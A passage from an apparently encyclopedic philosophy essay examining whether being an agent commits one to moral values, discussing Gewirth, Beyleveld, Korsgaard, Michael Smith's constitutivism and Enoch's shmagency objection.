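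Williams also objects that if Albert may claim a right to freedom because he wants it, he should equally claim a right to succeed in all his projects. Beyleveld's argument avoids this objection because the "ought" it starts from covers only what Albert needs whatever his projects are, such as freedom.

Beyleveld then lists the attitudes Albert could take to interference against his will.

| Albert's attitude | What follows for Albert |
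|---|---|
| Others are required to interfere | He ought to want the interference |
| Others have a right to interfere | He has a duty not to resist |
| Others are forbidden to interfere | He ought to oppose the interference |
| Others are neither forbidden nor given a right to interfere | Nothing follows about whether he ought to oppose it |

Albert has to oppose interference, which excludes the first two attitudes. Beyleveld argues that this also excludes the fourth, because a person who takes it allows himself not to oppose interference. This argument seems to repeat the step that Williams rejected. The rules of chess neither require nor forbid a player to protect her queen, but she usually ought to if she wants to win. Similarly, Albert can think that no rule covers interference and that his own needs give him every reason to fight it.

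Beyleveld also argues that Albert and Brenda ought to defend their own agency for the same reason, namely that each of them is an agent. He infers that Albert must regard Brenda's will as the supreme authority over what she does with her own person, and that he can't consistently override it.

Beyleveld considers the reply that an earthquake could also leave Brenda unable to defend herself. Her obligation to do so would then lapse, since nobody ought to do what is impossible, and Albert might think his attack removes it in the same way. Beyleveld answers that an attack, unlike an earthquake, comes from Albert's will. If Albert thinks he may attack, he makes Brenda's obligation depend on his will, even though he has granted that it depends on hers alone.

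But Albert may have granted only that Brenda, and nobody else, decides whether she ought to defend herself. He can accept this and still try to defeat her. For example, a general can agree that the enemy commander ought to defend a bridge, for the same reason he would defend it himself, and still order an attack.

Beyleveld also imagines that Albert happens to be impartial and treats Brenda's need for freedom just as he has to treat his own. Albert must then grant her a right to it. Beyleveld concludes that Albert's attitude toward his own need was a claim to a right all along, since Albert has only extended that attitude to Brenda. But Albert may have to grant the right only because he extended the attitude to her. A father who treats his daughter's hunger as his own has a reason to feed her, but this doesn't show he thinks strangers owe him a meal when he is hungry. The argument is more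 persuasive for people who already accept that everyone deserves equal concern, because it gives them a reason to protect other people's freedom and well-being first.

### A computer-checked version

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, translated Gewirth's argument into a formal language for Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof. They mention a proposal to use Gewirth's principle to limit the impact of artificial general intelligence. That proposal would depend on the argument holding for agents of every kind.

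To make the proof valid, they had to add premises that Gewirth hadn't stated. One is that being an agent is essential to any individual who is one. Another is that if something possible is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, there is an obligation to bring it about. They describe the second as the weakest implicit premise they could find.

The second of these premises closes the gap that Williams pointed out. The formal language labels each use of "good" with the agent who regards the thing as good, but it attaches no such label to the obligation. So the premise turns Albert's freedom being good for Albert into an obligation that isn't only Albert's, and someone who accepts the premise can't confine the obligation to her own conduct. But an agent who makes no moral judgements can reject the premise. She can still admit that she needs freedom, that she ought to defend it, and that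 Brenda ought to defend hers, without contradicting her refusal to help Brenda or leave her alone.

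## Does being an agent commit one to any particular values?

Gewirth's argument doesn't apply to an agent who knows what she needs but makes no moral claims on anyone. Constitutivists believe that some norms or values bind every agent, including her, because they are part of being an agent. Similarly, someone building a house can't excuse a leaking roof by saying that she never cared about keeping out the rain, because a structure that gives no shelter is hardly a house. If acting has standards of its own, they apply to everyone who acts, whatever else they want.

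If those standards included concern for other people, no fully coherent agent could be cruel. Korsgaard and Michael Smith have given the most detailed arguments for this kind of conclusion.

### Korsgaard's regress

Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can reflect on their desires. Suppose Ruth feels an urge to tell her colleague about her friend's marriage. A dog follows its urges, but Ruth can ask whether hers gives her a reason to speak, and while she is reflecting she can't act without an answer. Korsgaard thinks the answer comes from a practical identity, a description under which Ruth values herself and finds her life worth living. Ruth sees herself as a friend, and friends keep each other's secrets, so she has a reason not to tell her colleague.

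The argument, which Korsgaard published in 1996, then asks what gives such identities their importance:

1. Ruth can't act without treating something as a reason.
2. What she treats as a reason depends on a practical identity, such as being a friend.
3. She could give up that particular identity, but she needs to have some identity, because she is human and human beings need reasons to act.
4. So all her reasons depend on her humanity, and if she values anything, she has to value her humanity.
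5. Other people are human too, so she has to value their humanity as well.

According to *Korsgaard's Kantian Arguments for the Value of Humanity* (Kerstein 2020), Korsgaard holds that people who refuse to value humanity condemn themselves to complete practical scepticism, the view that we have no reason to do anything. "Humanity" here means the capacity to choose one's ends rationally.

The early steps don't commit Ruth to morality. Michael Garnett explains in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* that Korsgaard separates two Kantian principles. The categorical imperative requires a person to act only on principles she can will as universal laws. The moral law requires her to act only on principles that all rational beings could follow together in a workable system of cooperation. An egoist can satisfy the categorical imperative by willing that everyone pursue their own interests. Korsgaard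 accepts this, so she needs the steps about humanity to get from agency to morality.

### Valuing one's own humanity

In *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, Ridge quotes an early version of the fourth step, in which Korsgaard says that rational nature can be the condition of everything good only if it is itself unconditionally valuable. But something can generally be a condition of a good thing without being unconditionally valuable itself. A detective may love solving murders, which he can do only if people commit them, but he doesn't have to value murder.

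Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, replies that her argument doesn't need a general principle about conditions. She now says that to value a person is to treat that person's interests and choices as worth promoting or respecting. Suppose Ruth takes up the cello simply because she would like to play it. She treats her own interest as enough to make the lessons worthwhile, so she already values herself in this sense.

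The reply works well for hobbies, but people often pursue things they think matter independently of their own interest. A botanist who spends years saving a rare orchid may believe it would be worth saving even if she found it dull. Her work shows that she values the orchid, but it isn't clear that it shows she values herself. Korsgaard would say that the botanist is wrong about where value comes from, since Korsgaard denies that things have value before anyone values them. But even if the botanist's belief about value is false, her attitudes may still be coherent.

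The 2025 paper *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* interprets Korsgaard as saying that we all value our identity as potential citizens in a kingdom of ends, Kant's ideal community of rational beings who make laws together, rather than freedom in itself. This would make the step to other people much easier, because a citizen already has fellow citizens. But it makes the fourth step harder. Even if Ruth has to see herself as someone who chooses her own ends, she could do that without seeing herself as a member of a community that includes everyone.

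### Valuing everyone's humanity

Williams objected to Gewirth that an agent can admit that other people's needs matter to them as his matter to him, without having any reason to serve those needs. Korsgaard partly agrees. She grants that if reasons were essentially private, consistency wouldn't force her to take anyone else's into account (quoted in Samuel 2023, *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*).

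Korsgaard argued that reasons are no more private than the meanings of words. She modelled this on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was in principle impossible for others to understand. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You can't hear the question as mere noise. You realise that you would resent the treatment and would think your tormentor had a reason to stop. Korsgaard thinks that in following this thought you acknowledge that you and the stranger are each one person among others. In her view, the stranger has then given you a reason to stop.

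Understanding someone's reasons doesn't always mean sharing them, however. A bidder at an auction may hear a rival beg her to stop. She knows exactly why he wants the painting, and knows that in his place she would want the other bidder to stop too, but she can still think she has no reason to stop. Korsgaard could answer that his plea does give her a reason, which her own wish for the painting outweighs. Many bidders would probably feel some pull to stop, but Korsgaard needs to show that a bidder who felt none would be failing as an agent.

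In the 2021 paper, Korsgaard compares humanity to citizenship. If Ruth merely prizes intelligence, she might care about her own and not about anyone else's. But if she says that she may vote because she is a citizen, she can't deny the vote to another citizen of the same country. Korsgaard thinks that humanity gives people a similar standing. When Ruth treats her ends as good because she chose them, she claims the authority to make them good, and the grounds for that claim apply equally to everyone else.

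The comparison with a shared legislature assumes that everyone votes in the same country. Two monarchs can each recognise that the other rules by the same right of birth, without either obeying the other's laws. Likewise, Ruth could hold that each person's choices set ends only for that person. Korsgaard says that when we choose an end, we expect others not to interfere and even to help if we are in need. The comparison would be apt if everyone who chose an end demanded this as a matter of right, but an egoist needn't demand it, just as the monarchs don't demand it of each other.

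Korsgaard also thinks the commitment extends beyond human beings. She argues that when people pursue food, comfort and freedom from pain, they treat what is good for them as good absolutely. Since animals also have things that are good for them, she concludes that they too are ends in themselves. An egoist could resist this in the same way, by saying that his comfort is good only for him and a pig's only for the pig.

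Samuel raises a different worry, that Korsgaard's argument would yield the wrong kind of concern for others even if it succeeded. Suppose you promise yourself to smile at strangers more often. If you then scowl at one, you break a promise about strangers, but you didn't owe it to them. Duties to other people seem similar if they ultimately rest on what you must do to be an agent. They would explain why you ought to treat a victim better, but perhaps not why the victim in particular has a complaint against you.

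### A unified self

Korsgaard also argues from what makes an action a person's own. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999), she holds that an action has to come from the person as a whole, rather than from some force working in her, and that good actions are those chosen in a way that unifies her. Garnett gives a political example. A Canadian commentator who demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology speaks only for himself, but when the foreign minister makes the same demand, Canada makes it, because its constitution authorises the minister to speak for the country.

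Korsgaard thinks a person needs something like a constitution too. If Ruth followed whichever desire was strongest, she would be what Korsgaard calls a "mere heap" of impulses, and nothing she did would be her own action. To be the one who chooses between her desires, she has to identify with a principle that would also apply in relevantly similar circumstances.

Garnett doubts that an agent needs a principle in order to act. He uses Harry Frankfurt's example of a mother who has concluded that she ought to give up her child for adoption, but at the last moment can't bring herself to sign the papers. She still thinks the reasons favor adoption. She wants to act on her desire to keep this child, and has no view about what other mothers should do or what she would do with another child. Her decision expresses who she is, so it would be odd to say that she hasn't acted. Korsgaard might reply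 that the mother could step back from her desire and see it as one more force inside her. But people can also step back from their principles, and Garnett sees no reason why they couldn't see those as forces too.

*Agency and Responsibility* gives the example of Mary, who cheats on her taxes once to pay for her child's medical treatment and doesn't intend to do it again. Mary seems fully in control of what she does, yet Korsgaard's theory apparently implies that she isn't acting. Korsgaard has a better answer here than in the mother's case. Mary is afraid of getting caught, so she may well accept a general principle, such as that a parent may cheat once when the need is great and the risk is small. But if principles can contain conditions like these, requiring an agent to have a principle rules out very little.

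### Can an agent be fully bad?

If nobody can act without following the principles of practical reason, and those principles include morality, then it seems that nobody can act immorally, because a person who broke the principles wouldn't be acting.

Korsgaard answers by comparing bad actions to defective houses. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, and it stops being one only when it falls far enough short of the standards for houses. This answer works only if people can meet the standards of action to different degrees. Garnett points out that Korsgaard's argument about principles leaves no room for degrees, since a person either identifies with a principle or is a heap of impulses. Unity does come in degrees, because some principles unify a person better than others, but it is a more demanding standard. Korsgaard argued that an agent needs some principle, and she now has to show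 that an agent needs a principle that unifies the agent well.

Korsgaard also says that even the worst people are trying to act well, because there is no other way to try to act. *Agency and Responsibility* objects that this would make everyone morally good, at least for a Kantian who judges people by their intentions. The baseball player Roberto Clemente died in a plane crash while taking aid to earthquake victims in Nicaragua, and he deserves praise for trying. If an embezzler is also trying to do what is right, it is unclear why he deserves less praise. Korsgaard could reply that someone can try to do a thing without trying to do it well. A developer who skimps on the foundations is trying to build a house, because he means to sell one, but he isn't trying to build a good one. If the embezzler is like the developer, he is trying to act but not to act morally, and we can blame him. But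 this reply gives up the claim that he is trying to be good in any sense that matters to his victims.

Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, argues that Korsgaard can't adequately account for evil. The hardest cases for Korsgaard are people who are both evil and well organised. A man who subordinates his friendships, career and pleasures to one cruel purpose seems more unified than a decent woman torn between her children and her work. Korsgaard needs to show that the man's unity is only apparent, or that it would break down in circumstances where the woman's would survive. If Korsgaard appeals to the wrongness of his purpose, she is no longer deriving morality from unity.

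### Smith on convergence

Smith tries to reach a similar conclusion without Korsgaard's account of the self. *Swimming Upstream* discusses his approach, which ties a person's reasons to what she would want if she were ideally rational. In 1994 he took ideal rationality to include having all relevant information and a maximally coherent and unified set of desires.

Desires can become more unified when a general desire explains several particular ones. Suppose Ruth wants to protect the secrets of her friend, her sister and her neighbour, but doesn't care about her colleague's. She might come to want everyone to have control over what others know about them. This general desire makes sense of the three desires she already had, and it gives her a reason to protect her colleague's secrets too. Smith thought that if everyone improved their desires like this, with full information, they would all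 end up wanting the same things. He thought we presuppose this when we talk about reasons, since people who argue about what there is reason to do think they are looking for a shared answer.

But people can unify their desires from very different starting points. A man who enjoys humiliating his rival, his neighbour and his former teacher could come to want everyone humiliated. That general desire would explain his particular desires as well as Ruth's explains hers, and the demand for unity gives no reason to prefer her result. People who argue sincerely often come to agree, but this may be because they share a human nature and usually much of their upbringing. Smith accepted that convergence might not happen. If it doesn't, his theory implies that there are no reasons of the kind he described, so it can't show that the cruel man has a reason to change.

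### An ideal agent's desires

Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, gives another argument, which doesn't depend on people's desires converging. He borrows the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that, for some kinds of thing, we can tell what makes one good from knowing what it is. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar steals without getting caught. Smith thinks agents have a standard of this kind, unlike pebbles and clouds. An agent forms beliefs about the world and acts on them to get what it wants, so an ideal agent is extremely good at knowing the world and at satisfying its desires.

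The ability to satisfy one's desires can conflict with the ability to know the world. A novelist might want to believe that his new book is good, whether or not it is. If the book is terrible, he will still believe it is good if he is perfectly able to satisfy his desires, but not if he is perfectly able to know the world. Smith concludes that the Humean description of an ideal agent is contradictory, and that giving the agent further desires can make him more coherent.

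1. The ideal agent wants not to interfere with his own present pursuit of knowledge, and this desire overrides ordinary ones. The novelist therefore lets the evidence about his book decide what he believes.
2. Planning to deceive himself next year would be no better, so he also wants not to interfere with his later abilities, and wants to make sure that he will still have them. The same applies to his ability to satisfy his desires.
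3. He can control his present attitudes directly, but not his later ones, and in this respect his later self is like another person. It would be arbitrary to care about the abilities of one and not the other. So he wants not to interfere with anyone's abilities, and to help people have them where this depends on him.

Smith calls these the desires to help and not interfere. He thinks that what is good for an agent is what its ideal counterpart would want, so he concludes that every agent has a reason to help and not interfere. He derives more familiar duties from this. For example, a man who promises to meet a friend at the cinema and then doesn't bother to go has given her a false belief and wasted her evening. A father who teaches his daughter that books are useless, and that a girl can get ahead only by attaching herself to a powerful man, damages her ability to know the world and get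 what she wants from it.

If Smith is right, all ideal agents share some values, but they may still need to decide which of these take priority. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, considers someone who wants to take a drug that could impair his reasoning. Stopping him would interfere with his choice, but letting him take it would fail to protect his later abilities. Davis argues that non-interference should normally come first. Davis also notes that Smith's requirements concern people's rational abilities, not their welfare, so they don't generally require us to make people happy.

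### Does an ideal agent need those desires?

The desire that Smith gives the novelist settles the conflict rather than removing it. If the book is bad, the novelist still has an unsatisfied desire to believe that it is good. A Humean could reach the same result by saying that an ideal agent gives knowledge priority over wishful thinking, or has no desires to believe things regardless of the evidence. Smith would object to the second proposal on the grounds that an ideal agent has to be reliable in a wide range of possible circumstances, including some in which he has such a desire. The Humean can answer that the agent wouldn't be ideal in those circumstances.

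Smith considers the suggestion that we score agents separately for knowledge and for satisfying their desires, and accept that the two scores can diverge. He says we should accept this only if no additional attitude would make the agent more unified. But he is assuming that more unity always makes someone a better agent. A woman with two demanding careers may be less unified than a woman with one, but she isn't obviously a worse agent.

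*Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* defends Smith against a sustained critique by Michael Bukoski, who objects that Smith's case for these desires relies on indefensible premises and that his account of reasons can't show why they should matter to us. The paper also argues that critics have overlooked strengths in Smith's form of explanation.

The step to other people is harder to defend than the steps about the agent himself. Smith's own examples count against it. A good tennis player looks after her fitness for next season, but she doesn't have to look after her opponent's, and a good burglar needn't help other burglars. Smith would say that agency is different because an agent's later self is no closer to him, in the relevant way, than other people are. It's true that he has no more direct control over his later self than over other people, but most people think they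 have other ties to their later selves. Someone who denied those ties might also conclude that he has no reason to care about his later self. He would then treat his later self and other people alike, but without any concern for others.

Davis reports another argument of Smith's, that agents who want to use their abilities reliably have to depend on other people not to interfere. This gives an agent a reason to want others to leave him alone. But it gives him a reason to leave them alone only if they would retaliate or if he already thinks that similar cases should be treated alike. A sufficiently powerful agent doesn't need to fear retaliation.

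### Agents and shmagents

In 2006 the philosopher David Enoch raised an objection that would apply even if these arguments succeeded. Chess players have to follow the rules of chess, but someone who has no reason to play chess can ignore them. Enoch argued that constitutivists likewise have to show that we have a reason to be agents. He imagined a "shmagent", a being as much like an agent as possible but without whatever features the constitutivist says are essential to agency. When the constitutivist tells it that nobody can act without valuing humanity, the shmagent replies that it is happy to "shmact" instead. If the constitutivist offers it a reason to become an agent, that reason must come from somewhere other than the nature of agency.

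Constitutivists commonly reply that nobody can opt out of being an agent. Korsgaard says that choosing not to act "makes not acting a kind of action". And someone who asks whether to be an agent is already looking for reasons and intends to act on the answer.

In *Shmagency revisited*, Enoch (2011) replies that being unable to leave a game doesn't give a player a reason to play it well. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day may have no reason to try for checkmate. He also argues that it doesn't matter that a real shmagent couldn't ask for reasons, because the rest of us can ask whether the standards of agency have any authority, just as we can discuss a sceptic's doubts without being sceptics.

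The prisoner, though, can go through the motions and lose on purpose, whereas a constitutivist will say that nobody can merely go through the motions of acting. If every action includes trying to meet the standard, the prisoner is a poor comparison. Enoch can still ask why falling short would be a mistake.

Other philosophers have looked for a reply that doesn't depend on whether agency is escapable. Matthew Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), argues that philosophers on both sides have overestimated the objection because they have misunderstood where agency's standard gets its authority. Hille Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency can give agents reasons even if there is no reason to be an agent. This seems possible, since creatures that feel pain have reasons to keep their hands out of the fire whether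 or not they have a reason to be such creatures. The question is then whether the standards of agency give reasons in the way pain does, or more like the rules of chess, which give reasons only to people who have a reason to play.

Enoch has also criticised Smith's version specifically, in *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*. The title alludes to "the holy grail of moral philosophy", Smith's phrase for what the theory promises, an argument that each of us would choose to act morally if we responded rationally to our circumstances.

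Enoch's objection is about whether agents have reason to meet the standards of agency. It leaves open whether those standards limit what a coherent agent can value. If Korsgaard were right that nobody can value anything without valuing humanity, a cruel agent would be incoherent whether or not he had a reason to be an agent. But constitutivists can't make this true by definition. If they called only those who value humanity "agents", a clever torturer would count as a shmagent, but he would still be as dangerous and well organised as before.

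### Street's objection

Street objects to Korsgaard at an earlier point in the argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains that Street calls views like Korsgaard's "Kantian constructivism," on which formal requirements such as consistency lead everyone to the same reasons, whatever values they start with.

Korsgaard argues for the value of humanity by having Ruth step back from each particular identity and ask whether it matters that human beings have any identity at all. Street argues that if Ruth sets aside all her values to ask this, the question has no answer. She is like a judge at a flower show who has thrown away every criterion for judging flowers, including any criterion for choosing new ones. If she keeps some values, she can answer, but her answer will depend on which ones. Ruth might decide that human identities matter because she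 cares about her friends. Someone who cared only about his own glory might decide that his identity matters and that other people's don't.

Korsgaard's argument can avoid this problem if we read it as a transcendental argument, in which we start from something we accept and work out what makes it possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) presents it this way and gives its conclusion as the claim that valuing humanity is a condition of valuing anything. Ruth then never has to leave her own outlook, because she can start from valuing friendship and find that she couldn't do so without also valuing humanity.

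The encyclopedia gives the example of a Mafioso, who in Korsgaard's view fails as a rational agent because no universal principle could justify what he does. Read as a transcendental argument, her case against him would begin with something he values, such as loyalty to his family. He couldn't be loyal if he were unable to reflect and choose, so his loyalty depends on that capacity, which is one sense of "humanity". But it doesn't follow that he has to value the capacity, any more than the detective has to value murder. Even if he values it in himself, he may see his victims' capacity to choose as only an obstacle. The transcendental reading answers Street's complaint about the question, but it still depends on the two steps that Korsgaard's critics have found hardest to accept, that he must value his own humanity and that he must therefore value other people's.

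Samuel describes a near-consensus that a theory of agency thin enough to be uncontroversial can't yield any substantive requirements. Samuel proposes starting from a richer theory, inspired by Fichte and Hegel, on which an agent must stand in relations of mutual recognition with other agents. On this theory, concern for others doesn't have to come from reflection on oneself, because being an agent already involves other people. But slaveholders recognised one another as equals, kept their promises to each other and argued about what they had reason to do. If that was enough to make them agents, being an agent requires recognising some other people, but not everyone.
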